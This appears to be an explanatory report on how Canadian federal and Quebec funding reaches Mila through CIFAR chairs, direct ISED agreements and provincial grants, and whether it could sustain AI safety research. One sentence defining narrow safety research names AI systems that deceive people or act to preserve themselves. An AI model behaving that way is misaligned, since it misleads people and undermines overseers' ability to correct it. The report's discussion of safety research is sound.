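# How the Canadian and Quebec governments fund Mila, and whether that money can sustain AI safety research

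## What Mila is and how governments pay for it

Mila, or the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit research institute in Montreal. Its researchers specialise in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that lies behind most of today's AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it, and has since become a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI. Much of Mila's money comes from two governments, Canada's and Quebec's. Whether that money could sustain research on AI safety turns on fairly dull matters: who signs the cheque, what the contract allows, when it runs out, and whose books the cost of a researcher lands in. (Dollar amounts are Canadian unless marked otherwise.)

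### A university laboratory that became a non-profit

Bengio, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, started the laboratory in 1993, according to Mila's history. In 2017 it became a collaboration between that university and McGill, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal as close partners. Mila became a non-profit organization in 2018 and opened new premises in the Mile-Ex neighbourhood in 2019.

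As a non-profit, Mila can sign contracts in its own name, so governments can pay it directly. A laboratory inside a university usually can't sign its own contracts, so a government that wants to support it pays the university. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, the public register of federal awards, lists Mila as a recipient in its own right, under the heading "not-for-profit organization or charity".

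Mila has grown quickly since. Mila (2021) counted about 200 student researchers at the start and more than 800 by November 2021, along with about 87 professors. *Leading in a New Era*, the institute's 2024–25 impact report, lists 1,222 student researchers as of October 2025 and 197 professors, 42 of whom had joined in the past year. Two thirds of the students came from outside Canada. Valérie Pisano is president and chief executive. Bengio stepped down as scientific director in 2025 to concentrate on AI safety and global policy, and was succeeded by Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's AI research lab in Montreal.

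More than ten universities and schools employ Mila's professors. Mila has its own staff too, such as project managers and an applied research team, but it tells prospective students that it is "a research institute - not a university" (Mila, 2024), and it grants no degrees. A student joins Mila by getting into a university such as McGill or the Université de Montréal and finding a supervisor who belongs to Mila.

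A Mila professor's job, affiliation and research award can come from three different organizations. AJung Moon, who works on safeguards for robots, is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill and a "core academic member" of Mila. Moon now also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a multi-year research award to a professor at one of Canada's national AI institutes, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. David Meger, a McGill roboticist, won the same kind of chair but is only an associate member of Mila. According to Mila's *Frequently Asked Questions*, students of core members can use Mila's computers, but students of associate members can't.

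### Why no single budget shows the whole

A doctoral student researching AI safety at Mila might work under a McGill professor, whose salary the university pays. The student's stipend, which averages $25,000 to $31,000 a year by Mila's figures, usually comes from the professor's research funds. Mila provides the desk and everyday computing. If the experiments need more computing power than Mila's machines provide, the student may move them to TamIA, a cluster for academic AI research that Mila launched with Université Laval and Calcul Québec in April 2025. TamIA is on Laval's campus and belongs to a national computing programme with its own federal budget.

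The professors' own grants are the hardest part of Mila's funding to trace. Agencies award them to individual researchers at their universities, so they generally appear in the universities' accounts rather than Mila's. One round of infrastructure grants gives an idea of the scale. In it, 25 McGill professors, in fields from physics to food science, won $7.7 million in federal money, which Quebec agreed to match, according to McGill University's *25 professeures et professeurs de McGill obtiennent 7,7 M$ en financement*.

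Stipends alone would total between $24 million and $38 million a year if each of the 1,222 student researchers received between $20,000 (the bottom of the usual range for a master's student) and $31,000 (the top for a doctoral student). This estimate shows only the order of magnitude, since some students may get nothing and many get more than the average. Mila reports total spending of $54.7 million for 2024–25, on income of $57.2 million. Part of the stipend money may well pass through Mila, so the stipend estimate and Mila's spending may overlap.

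Those totals leave out the professors' university salaries and about $2.6 million of spending on LawZero, the legally separate non-profit safety laboratory that Bengio launched in June 2025 with Mila as its incubator. Adding up everyone's budgets wouldn't give an accurate total, because the same dollar can appear in the federal department's budget, in the books of the intermediary that passes it on, and again at Mila.

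### The funders and their three routes

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department in charge of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The strategy began in 2017 and funds AI research, talent and commercialization, mainly through three national AI institutes: Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. ISED delegates the research part to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that ISED says was founded in 1982. CIFAR's budget for its core activities was about $21 million a year, according to an evaluation by the Government of Canada (2022). The strategy money is separate and comes under its own contract. Quebec's funder is the Ministry of Economy, Innovation and Energy (MEIE).

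Much of the federal research money goes through CIFAR. ISED signs a contract with CIFAR, which pays for research chairs and helps maintain research and training centres at the three institutes. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives $208 million over ten years for this work across the country.

ISED also signs agreements directly with Mila. Their purpose has mostly been to help businesses develop and use AI, though the Government of Canada register also lists a 2025–26 to 2028–29 agreement for a research computing cluster.

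Quebec funds Mila through grants. The latest is $36 million, which Mila describes as support for AI research and talent. BetaKit reported in *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research* that the money comes from the province's five-year research and innovation strategy.

Organizations that lobby the federal government have to disclose the public money they receive. The Investigative Journalism Foundation, or IJF, publishes these filings in a database, and Mila's registration of July 2025 shows all three routes at work:

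| Route | Who pays Mila | Main purpose | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through CIFAR | CIFAR, mostly with federal money | Research chairs, research and training | $7,873,865 |
| Direct federal agreement | ISED | Business use of AI; computing from 2025–26 | $5,869,931 |
| Quebec grant | MEIE | Research and talent | $7,244,000 |

The National Research Council, a federal agency, and the City of Montreal together added about $240,000, bringing the total to $21.2 million. This total and the $57.2 million of income in Mila's accounts measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the public share of Mila's income.

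### Announced, committed and received

Announced money is a sum stated by a minister or in a budget. Committed money is a sum in a signed agreement, with conditions and usually a schedule. Received money has reached the institute.

In September 2026 the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that new funding for Mila's work on open-source AI was "in the tens of millions" but declined to give the final number. The money had only been announced, and Pisano confirmed that Mila was still negotiating it (McLauchlan, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*).

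Journalists and governments use the word "commitment" loosely. When Ottawa published its new AI strategy, AI for All, in June 2026, BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reported over $200 million in "financial commitments" to the three institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body. These were announcements rather than commitments in the stricter sense, because a strategy document isn't a contract.

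Signing a funding agreement can take a while after a budget offers the money. The 2021 federal budget offered each institute up to $20 million over five fiscal years, starting with 2021–22. Both governments' fiscal years run from April 1 to March 31. The Government of Canada register dates Mila's agreement to the fourth quarter of 2021–22 (January to March 2022), when the first of the five years was nearly over.

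Funding can also go unspent after an agreement is signed. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) reports that the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the national AI computing programme, spent none of the $618,628 its agreement provided for 2022–23. The next year it spent $1.2 million of $2.3 million. The national institutes, by contrast, kept to the spending schedules in their agreements, so for Mila the wait for a signature looks like the bigger risk.

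An invented example shows how a five-year announcement turns into yearly payments. Suppose a spring budget promises an institute $30 million over five years, an average of $6 million a year. The department keeps $2 million to run the programme and signs an agreement for the other $28 million in January, with three months of the first year left. The agreement schedules smaller payments at first because the institute has to hire people. Hiring takes even longer than planned, so the institute claims $1 million less than the agreement allows in each of the first two years. The department eventually agrees to move the unspent $2 million into a sixth year.

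| Fiscal year | Announced, divided by five ($ million) | Committed in the original agreement ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 28 | 28 |

In year 2 the programme is worth $6 million, $5 million or $4 million, depending on the column. If the department had refused the extra year, the institute would have lost the last $2 million. Such extensions do happen. The Government of Canada register shows that an amendment of March 14, 2025 extended Mila's own agreement to 2026–27, and ISED's evaluation mentions several changes to the timing of CIFAR's money.

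When a government pays for a building or a computer, a non-profit typically records the money as income over the years it uses the asset. Mila's revenue chart has a category for this, so its income in a given year isn't the same as the cash it received that year.

ISED funds the strategy mainly through contribution agreements, which pay for stated activities and require reports. A grant usually carries fewer conditions. The institutes' agreements also allot 15% for operations and maintenance; Mila had used 12% at the time of the evaluation. An institute may spend core funding on its general running and research, whereas earmarked funding has a stated purpose, like the federal money for Mila's computing cluster.

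Money is earmarked for safety when a document reserves it for AI safety research. General funding can also support safety research. People interviewed for ISED's evaluation praised the CIFAR chairs because five years of flexible funding let researchers switch topics quickly, and the evaluation gave AI safety as the example. But a professor who uses general funding to move into safety can also use it to move to another topic.

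### Two senses of AI safety research

In the narrow sense, AI safety research is work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, such as systems that deceive people or act to preserve themselves. The broad sense also includes work on robustness, fairness, privacy and misuse.

Mila's impact report includes both kinds of work. LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, fits the narrow sense. The system would explain the world truthfully instead of acting in it on its own. OpenFake, a dataset that Mila researchers built for testing deepfake detectors on politically relevant material, fits the broad sense, as does a McGill and Mila review of nearly 800 measures of AI's social and ethical effects.

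Some work is harder to classify as either reliability or safety research. One Mila team fed AI models degraded or meaningless inputs and found internal "concept units" that switched on anyway, in effect adding meaning that the inputs lacked. The team wanted to stop hallucinations, a fairly ordinary reliability problem, but looking inside a model to see why it misbehaves is also a standard approach in narrow safety research.

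The term "AI safety" covers a wide range of work. In 2025 Mila opened an AI Safety studio, a team for applied projects, and its first project deals with the misuse of chatbots by people in psychological distress, which is a serious problem and a safety issue in the broad sense. Even the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which covers the most advanced systems, lists workforce disruption and loss of privacy among its risks. A government could therefore put substantial sums into "AI safety" at Mila without paying for any work on the dangers that led Bengio to start LawZero.

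## Federal money through CIFAR and its research chairs

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old startup that University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two graduate students. Other American companies began hiring AI students and professors out of Canada, and university administrators and business executives lobbied for public money to keep them there. *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2022) traces the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy to that lobbying.

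In its March 2017 budget, the federal government announced $125 million for CIFAR to recruit leading researchers and train students. David McFarlane, then director of policy to the innovation minister, told Hemmadi that the idea was easy to back and that the hard part was satisfying the regions. The programme ended up with three hubs, each with a well-known scientist in the top research role: Bengio at Mila, Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), at Amii in Edmonton. Mila has shared the money with the other two hubs ever since.

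### The first phase, 2017 to 2022

ISED dates the first phase from 2017 to 2022, so the $125 million averaged $25 million a year. Most of it was for the chairs. The Canadian business news site The Logic put their budget at $86.5 million in *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*, published when CIFAR was adding 17 chairs to its first 29. The remaining $38.5 million had to cover everything else, including the three institutes, national training programmes and research on the effects of AI on society.

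By January 2022 the strategy had helped universities pay for 109 chairs, according to a report that CIFAR commissioned from the consulting firm Accenture. If the whole $86.5 million went to those 109 researchers, each received about $790,000 on average. This is rough because CIFAR may have moved money between headings and some awards probably ran past the end of the phase.

### How a chair works

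The institutes seem to nominate the candidates for chairs, and CIFAR announces the appointments. The original programme paid the institutes to work with universities on recruitment, and CIFAR's list of awards for May 2026 puts the Vector Institute's two newcomers under the heading "Nominations" (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). CIFAR's page on the programme explains what the chairs are for, but it doesn't name the reviewers or give a standard amount or the criteria for renewal.

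Each chair comes with five years of dedicated funding (Brooks, 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada*), and CIFAR can renew it for another term. Sutton held a chair in the first phase and won a renewal in 2026.

In May 2026 CIFAR put $24 million into 42 chairs, an average of about $571,000 each, or $114,000 a year over five years. Individual awards may well differ, for instance between new appointments and renewals. At the stipends Mila reports, $114,000 a year would support about four doctoral students, with nothing left for equipment, travel or a postdoctoral researcher. A chair can therefore keep a small research group going, but a professor who wants a large one also needs other grants.

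Chairholders may spend the money on their research programmes, training for graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, and collaboration with researchers elsewhere in Canada. The chairs also "help AI institutes and schools pay for faculty and their labs", according to *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026). If some of the money covers a professor's salary, less than $114,000 a year is left for students.

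The money that CIFAR spends on the institutes' research and training centres doesn't depend on any one professor, so it's closer to core funding.

### The second phase and its breakdown

The April 2021 federal budget renewed the strategy with $443.8 million. Mila (2022) published a breakdown of the money when the government launched the second phase in June 2022, and ISED gives dates for most of the items.

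| Purpose | Recipient | Announced ($ million) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic talent; research and training centres at the institutes | CIFAR | 160 | 2021–22 to 2030–31 |
| CIFAR's research, training and knowledge-sharing programmes | CIFAR | 48 | 2021–22 to 2030–31 |
| Business use of AI | Mila, Amii and Vector | 60 | 2021–22 to 2025–26 |
| Business use of AI | Global Innovation Clusters | 125 | Five years |
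| Standards | Standards Council of Canada | 8.6 | 2021–22 to 2025–26 |
| Computing for researchers | Digital Research Alliance of Canada | 40 | 2022–23 to 2026–27 |
| Total | | 441.6 | |

The lines add up to $2.2 million less than the budget figure. Hemmadi's articles put the talent money at $162.2 million, which accounts for the whole difference. ISED may have kept the $2.2 million for its own costs, although Hemmadi says CIFAR administers the full $162.2 million.

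The first two lines add up to CIFAR's $208 million. *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022) gives the amount as "up to $208 million", so the figure is best read as a ceiling. The $48 million line is for CIFAR's own programmes, so it isn't money for the institutes.

The announced total more than tripled between the two phases, but annual funding for research fell. CIFAR had an average of $25 million a year in the first phase. In the second, it has $20.8 million a year counting both funding lines, or $16 million counting only the one for talent and the institutes' centres. These are averages of announced money, and unspent funds from the first phase may have made the drop smaller. Commercialization got $185 million over only five years, or $37 million a year.

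The shift addressed a common complaint. In February 2020, a working group of the government's AI advisory council had called for subsidies to help businesses work with researchers, among other measures. Some technology executives went further and argued that Canada was paying to educate people whose work enriched foreign companies.

ISED lists another $174 million from the 2024 Fall Economic Statement, a kind of mid-year budget. Of this, $24 million was for the institutes' work with businesses, and none is listed under CIFAR. This brought the federal money announced for the strategy since 2017 to $742.8 million. CIFAR's share, counting the whole first phase, was $333 million over 14 years.

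### The last $24 million

CIFAR's money was due to last until 2031, but CIFAR had to commit it well before then, because an award made in 2026 runs for five years. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, for more. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, describes the proposal, which The Logic obtained through an access to information request:

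| Purpose | Requested ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Extending the chairs programme to 2036 | 186 |
| Helping businesses commercialize and adopt AI | 108 |
| A venture fund for companies that scientists lead | 75 |
| Administration and operations of the strategy | 65 |
| Total | 434 |

The four organizations warned that after March 2026 Canada would have no way to recruit more AI researchers. Professors usually start looking for a new job up to a year before they move, so even a short funding gap can mean missing a recruiting season. The November 2025 budget didn't include the money, although both earlier versions of the strategy had funded these organizations, as the news site paNOW pointed out. Solomon's office said it would decide about the chairs as part of a new national strategy.

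On May 21, 2026, CIFAR named 42 chairs at nine universities and gave the new national total as 143. This was the last batch funded from the 2021 budget, and the $24 million behind it was the last of that budget's $162.2 million. The press release called the $24 million an investment by the Government of Canada and CIFAR, which could easily be read as new federal money.

CIFAR's list of names breaks down as follows:

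| Institute | New chairs | Renewed chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Amii | 20 | 12 |
| Mila | 0 | 5 |
| Vector Institute | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 20 |

Mila's five renewals went to Glen Berseth, Foutse Khomh, Hugo Larochelle, Timothy O'Donnell and Dhanya Sridhar, and the batch added no new Mila professors to the programme. At the average value, the renewals would be worth about $2.9 million over five years, or $570,000 a year.

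Amii's large share partly reflects a recruiting drive. Its chief executive, Cam Linke, has been looking for people outside computer science who can bring AI into their own fields, and one of the new chairs is a biologist from Florida. Mila may also have filled its places earlier. More chairs nationally doesn't necessarily mean more money in Montreal.

Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the programme had reached "absolute critical mass". She also said that talk of a new strategy had been enough to keep the programme going, and that without it "we would be in trouble". The first of the existing awards could run out as early as March 2027.

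### AI for All

Two weeks later, on June 4, 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All, which is set out in the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The strategy's six pillars include online safety, AI training, computing infrastructure and alliances with other countries. Its central aim is to get Canadians to use AI. The government wants 60% of businesses to have adopted it by 2034, up from 12% now.

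BetaKit put the spending at $2.3 billion. The strategy itself gives no total, but it does attach amounts to ten measures that it presents as new. They come to about $2.36 billion, assuming that none of them overlap. (The count leaves out money from Budget 2025, earlier computing programmes and $500 million in financing from the Business Development Bank of Canada.)

| Measure | Announced ($ million) |
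|---|---|
| Affordable computing for smaller businesses | 700 |
| Regional programmes for business use of AI | 500 |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 |
| First "AI mission", in health care | 200 |
| Two health data programmes | 200 |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | 130 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) | 50 |
| AI tools for creative workers | 50 |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | 30 |
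| More Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | No amount given |
| Total | 2,360 |

The three institutes' $130 million is between 5% and 6% of the total and is for turning research into companies. Under the strategy, the institutes are to "convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies" and write guides to help particular industries use AI. They got more than the $108 million they sought for this work in their 2025 proposal, but the new amount also covers posts for startup founders, so the two programmes aren't quite the same.

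The strategy promises to increase the number of research chairs "from 130 to nearly 200" but gives no cost for the expansion. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) listed the chairs among the strategy's investments in talent. BetaKit's figure of roughly 70 more appointments follows from the starting count of 130. But CIFAR had announced a total of 143 two weeks earlier, and University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* (2026) gives 143 as the starting point, which would make the expansion at most 57 chairs. The 130 may be an older figure that nobody updated after CIFAR's May announcement.

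At May's average value, 57 more chairs would cost about $33 million for one five-year term, and 70 would cost about $40 million. Both amounts are small next to the $700 million for business computing. Renewing all 143 existing chairs for five years would cost far more, about $82 million at the same average, before any payments to maintain the institutes' research centres. A government could meet the target of 200 chairs for a year or two without securing the programme's future.

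Some money has evidently become available since. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) reported in October that CIFAR had created six new chairs, including one for Eva Portelance, a Mila researcher who studies how children acquire language and what AI can learn from it. McGill University also reported six new chairs, including chairs for AJung Moon and David Meger. Both universities describe the programme as part of AI for All. They are probably referring to the same six chairs, in which case Mila got half of them.

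CIFAR had allocated the last of the 2021 money in May, so it must have paid for the October chairs with new federal funds or with awards that other researchers had given up. McGill also mentions O'Donnell's renewal, which CIFAR had already announced in May, so adding up press releases could count the same chair twice.

### What CIFAR pays Mila and what it pays for professors

CIFAR's directory links at least 40 chairs to Mila. Those 40 don't include Larochelle and Sridhar, whom CIFAR renewed in May, or the three who joined in the autumn, so Mila has at least 45. If nobody has left since May, the national total is about 149, and Mila has at least 30% of it. Larochelle called the programme "the cornerstone of our scientific ecosystem" in Mila's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). But most of Mila's professors, who number about 197, don't hold a chair.

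Mila's July 2025 lobbying registration lists $7.9 million received from CIFAR. This could be money for Mila's own research and training centre, chair money that Mila passes on to universities, or both. Neither the registration nor ISED's description of the strategy separates the two.

The $7.9 million seems to include at least part of the chair money. If all of it was for Mila's centre, and Amii and the Vector Institute each received about as much, CIFAR would have paid the three institutes nearly $24 million in a year before funding any chairs. The second phase gives CIFAR an average of $16 million a year for the centres and chairs together. Mila might have received more than the other two, or CIFAR might have been spending money left from the first phase, but the difference or the leftover sum would have to be large.

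Mila's 45 chairs would cost about $5.1 million a year at the May 2026 average chair value and $7.1 million at the first-phase average. If all of that passed through Mila, the $7.9 million would leave between $0.8 million and $2.8 million for the centre. Mila would then have much less than $7.9 million to spend freely, because most of it would be committed to particular professors' research.

If CIFAR instead pays the universities directly for some chairs, Mila keeps more of the $7.9 million, and its professors also bring in federal money that doesn't appear in Mila's accounts. Either way, the chairs support research by Mila's professors, but only the centre money could pay for something that no single professor would take on, such as a permanent team of engineers for safety experiments.

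### Did the chairs attract and keep researchers?

CIFAR reported in 2022 that the strategy had recruited more than 100 chairs, half of them from abroad. Mila added that the three institutes had trained more than 1,500 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows since 2017. These counts don't measure how many of those people would have come without the strategy.

The timing makes that difficult to judge. Facebook announced an AI lab in Montreal in September 2017, six months after the budget, and DeepMind, a British AI company owned by Google's parent company, chose Edmonton for its first foreign lab the same year. Provinces were also funding the institutes. A researcher who moved to Canada in 2018 might have come for the chair, for a part-time job at one of these labs, because other good researchers were moving there, or for all three reasons.

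Sutton told Hemmadi that the University of Alberta had grown from about 10 core AI researchers to 35 in five years, and credited both the federal strategy and provincial support. Sutton describes himself as a libertarian who opposes government meddling, so his praise is a bit more credible than it would be from someone who favors public spending. But his institute received the money, and his account doesn't show how much each government contributed to the growth.

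The main official evidence on the second phase is ISED's 2025 evaluation, in which interviewees praised the chairs' flexibility. Interviews can show why researchers like an award, but they are poor evidence of how many would have left without it, because few grant holders are well placed to say that their grant made no difference. The Accenture report doesn't settle this either, because CIFAR commissioned it and its figures on chairs and students count what the strategy paid for.

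A better test of whether the chairs keep researchers in Canada would compare those who narrowly won a chair with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group were still there five years later. The result might well be inconclusive, because there are fewer than 200 chairs in all and perhaps few near misses.

The evidence on retaining researchers is slightly better. AI for All reports 130 current chairs and more than 150 researchers funded since the programme began. If both figures date from the same time, more than 20 people had left the programme in about nine years. Some of them may have retired or taken jobs elsewhere in Canada, so the number who emigrated is probably lower. That looks like good retention in a field where companies offer very high salaries.

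Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, all professors at the University of Alberta, led DeepMind's Edmonton lab until the company closed it. All three are still at the university, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in May 2026. The chairs may have helped keep them there, but they were professors in Edmonton before DeepMind arrived and might have stayed on their university salaries alone.

CIFAR and the institutes were more pessimistic in their 2025 proposal for more money, which named professors who had left Canadian universities for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. The organizations had an obvious incentive to stress losses when asking for money, and they have a similar incentive to stress successes in press releases. Strome gave a more balanced account in 2026, saying that Silicon Valley pays more but some leading researchers still choose Canada for the quality of life and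 the chance to join a strong network.

A professor who stays in Canada may still spend part of their time working for a company. In 2022 Louis Têtu, who ran the Quebec software company Coveo, complained to Hemmadi that "the head of AI at McGill is on the Facebook payroll". Têtu meant Joelle Pineau, who led Facebook's Montreal lab while working at McGill. CIFAR's directory now lists Pineau with McGill, Mila and Cohere, a Canadian AI company. At least seven of the 40 Mila chairs in the directory are also listed with companies, such as Microsoft, Samsung, ServiceNow and Google's AI labs. Some entries look old, so the current number may differ.

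Defenders of the arrangement have fair replies. Garth Gibson, then chief executive of the Vector Institute, argued that Canadian companies had failed to see the value of the research and that foreign ones had been quicker. Strome pointed out that the chairs publish their work openly, so anyone can use it. Linke added that professors with company jobs still train students, most of whom go to work elsewhere.

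## Federal agreements signed directly with Mila

Mila's direct agreements with the federal government mostly pay for computers and help for businesses, whereas CIFAR's chairs pay for individual professors' research. Three recent agreements in the Government of Canada register total about $48 million.

| Federal body | Purpose | Committed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISED | Helping organizations develop and use AI | $28,000,000 | April 2021 to March 2027 |
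| ISED | A research computing cluster | $19,728,023 | April 2025 to March 2029 |
| National Research Council | Coaching companies in machine learning | $299,000 | April 2024 to March 2026 |

All three are contribution agreements, and Mila doesn't have to pay any of the $28 million back.

### From $20 million to $28 million

ISED signed the largest of these agreements in early 2022. It was then worth $20 million and due to end in March 2026.

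The original Government of Canada entry gives February 14, 2022 as the agreement's start date. A later entry moves the start back to April 19, 2021, the day the government presented the 2021 budget, without giving a reason. The earlier date may mean that Mila could charge ISED for work done before signing, in which case the ten-month wait for a contract did less damage than it seems.

The amendment of March 14, 2025 raised the agreement's value to $28 million and added a year. Mila's entry mentions only the extra year, but the entries for the other two institutes show that the money came from the 2024 Fall Economic Statement. ISED raised the Vector Institute's and Amii's agreements to $28 million on March 18 and attributed the increase to that statement. The three increases of $8 million add up to the $24 million that the statement provided for the institutes' work with businesses.

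The same statement includes a March 12, 2025 amendment that added $67.6 million for Scale AI, a Montreal organization that helps companies pay for AI projects. That is more than eight times Mila's increase, so Mila isn't the main recipient even of federal support for business AI in Montreal.

The register lists Mila's 2025 amendment as the second. The first probably didn't change the amount, since the original $20 million and the $8 million from the statement add up to $28 million. The Vector Institute's first amendment, from February 2023, gives no new value either.

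The $28 million averages about $4.7 million a year over six fiscal years. Mila's July 2025 lobbying registration in the IJF database lists $5.9 million from ISED. Most of that probably came from this agreement, because the computing agreement had started only that April. An above-average payment would fit a schedule of rising payments.

### What Mila has to deliver

ISED expects five results from the $28 million:

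- Mila works with businesses, health organizations and non-profits.
- This work creates innovations.
- The partners become better able to develop, adopt, use or commercialize AI.
- The partners' employees learn new skills.
- The work produces economic and social benefits.

Each of these depends on a partner outside Mila. The list omits scientific papers, discoveries and graduate students, which a research institute would normally count.

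If a hospital wanted to predict how many patients would arrive in its emergency room each day, Mila's applied research team could build a model with the hospital's analysts and teach them to maintain it. That project would meet at least four of the five expectations. If a Mila professor developed a better forecasting method alone and published it, the paper might help far more hospitals but would be hard to count under this agreement.

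The register lists purposes and expected results but not eligible costs, so it doesn't show whether ISED would pay, for instance, part of a professor's salary. The money for Mila's own operations is limited. If the 15% allotment that ISED's evaluation describes applies to the full $28 million, Mila would have $4.2 million for operations, or $700,000 a year.

The National Research Council's agreement is narrower still. Advisers in the council's programme for small and medium-sized firms refer clients to Mila, where researchers and technical staff coach them in using machine learning in their products. The council has amended the agreement three times and extended it by a year. The agreement is worth $299,000 over two years, which might pay for one or two people.

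### A cluster for researchers and industry

The main deliverable of the computing agreement is a new computing cluster for AI research. In its description, ISED also mentions Canadian datasets, secure storage and advanced software tools, so some of the money may go to those.

The Vector Institute and Amii have computing agreements for exactly the same dates and amount as Mila's. ISED seems to have split a fixed sum equally among the three institutes rather than working out what each needed. The three agreements total $59.2 million.

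That is about 30% of the maximum of $200 million that the Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* allows for expanding existing public computing quickly. The strategy named the AI institutes, the National Research Council and the Digital Research Alliance as possible routes for this money, and the agreements' stated purpose matches that part of the strategy almost word for word. Most of the strategy's $2 billion, announced in the 2024 budget, is for other things, including private data centres, a new public supercomputer and a fund that helps businesses buy computing time.

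On September 17, 2026, Université Laval (2026) announced that it was building a high-performance AI cluster on its Quebec City campus with Mila and the Vector Institute, and that it expected the cluster to be fully operational that autumn. Judging by the partners and the timing, the two institutes' computing agreements are probably paying for it, since each institute had a contract to add a cluster. If they pooled all the money from these agreements, they would have $39.5 million, but they may have kept some of it for other equipment.

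This cluster is separate from TamIA, the older one on the same campus. TamIA cost $21.6 million, according to Université Laval (2025). The federal government paid $13 million of that through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, Quebec paid $6.4 million, and partners paid the rest. According to Mila, TamIA's full size is 75 servers with 4,000 processor cores and 38,000 gigabytes of memory.

TamIA is for academic research, and eligible researchers anywhere in Canada can apply, whereas Mila's newer agreement offers access to "researchers and industry" without setting each group's share of the time. If companies take a large share, students may gain less from the new machines than the price suggests.

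The agreement makes Mila look richer than it is. If the inference about Laval is right, much of the $19.7 million will pass through Mila to equipment suppliers and a university in another city. Mila's researchers get faster machines, which matter a great deal in their field, but the institute can't use the money to hire more scientists.

### More money for startups

AI for All promises the three institutes $130 million, part of which will support founders-in-residence, people who build startups on research ideas at one of the institutes. ISED has split the money equally among the institutes in each agreement so far. If it does so again, Mila would get about $43 million, or $8.7 million a year over five years, which is nearly twice the annual average under the current business agreement. The money has been announced, but Mila needs a new or amended contract before it can spend its share.

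The institutes' startups may also get private investment. Mila and Inovia Capital, a Canadian venture capital firm, have launched the Venture Scientist Fund, which aims to raise US$100 million and back at least 55 startups from any of the three institutes. If it meets both targets exactly, each startup would get an average of US$1.8 million before fees. CIFAR and the institutes had asked Ottawa to pay for a similar fund in 2025. The US$100 million is a fundraising target, so it shouldn't be counted as public money. The fund will invest what it raises in companies, and its investors will expect a return.

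Mila's leadership doesn't seem to see this work as a distraction from research. Pisano told BetaKit that Mila wants to keep talented people in Canada and give them the resources for research, but "more importantly" to create innovations with social and economic impact. The government's reasoning is similar.

### The open-source assignment

Ottawa has also started assigning parts of the strategy to individual institutes. Amii got a $13 million national programme to teach Canadians about AI. In September 2026, Mila got responsibility for open-source AI, meaning models that people can typically download, modify and use for free.

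Mila's main project for this is a partnership it began in March 2026 with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The two organizations want to make open-source models as easy for businesses to use as commercial services like ChatGPT. Good open models already exist, but Mozilla says a small company or charity usually lacks the engineers to connect one to its own files, secure it and keep it running. Mozilla's survey found that 79% of developers who add AI features use open models, but only 53% of teams reach a working product.

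The project has two parts. The first is a set of published standards for how the components of an AI system fit together, so that a user can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The second is a working version that an organization can install on machines it chooses. A small manufacturer, for example, could use an assistant to search its manuals and draft reports without sending confidential files to an outside company. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* that Mila leads the technical work and that the partners expect to publish working standards within six months, which would be by about March 2027.

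Mozilla is contributing an initial $5 million. Hypertec, a Montreal computing company, is adding $1 million in the first year to help get the software running on Hypertec hardware. Mila has assigned a team of researchers to the effort, according to *Mila and Mozilla launch project* (Hemmadi, 2026).

The federal contribution is likely to be much larger. Solomon's phrase "tens of millions" implies at least $20 million, which would make it comparable to Mila's whole business agreement. Mila was still negotiating on September 17, when McLauchlan reported the talks, and Mozilla's announcement that day mentioned federal support without giving an amount. It's unclear whether Mila and the government have agreed on a figure since. Until they sign an agreement, the known outside funding for the national responsibility Mila has taken on is $6 million, all of it from companies and a foreign organization.

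### Where safety research could fit

None of the three signed agreements reserves money for AI safety. Some safety work could still qualify, especially in the broad sense.

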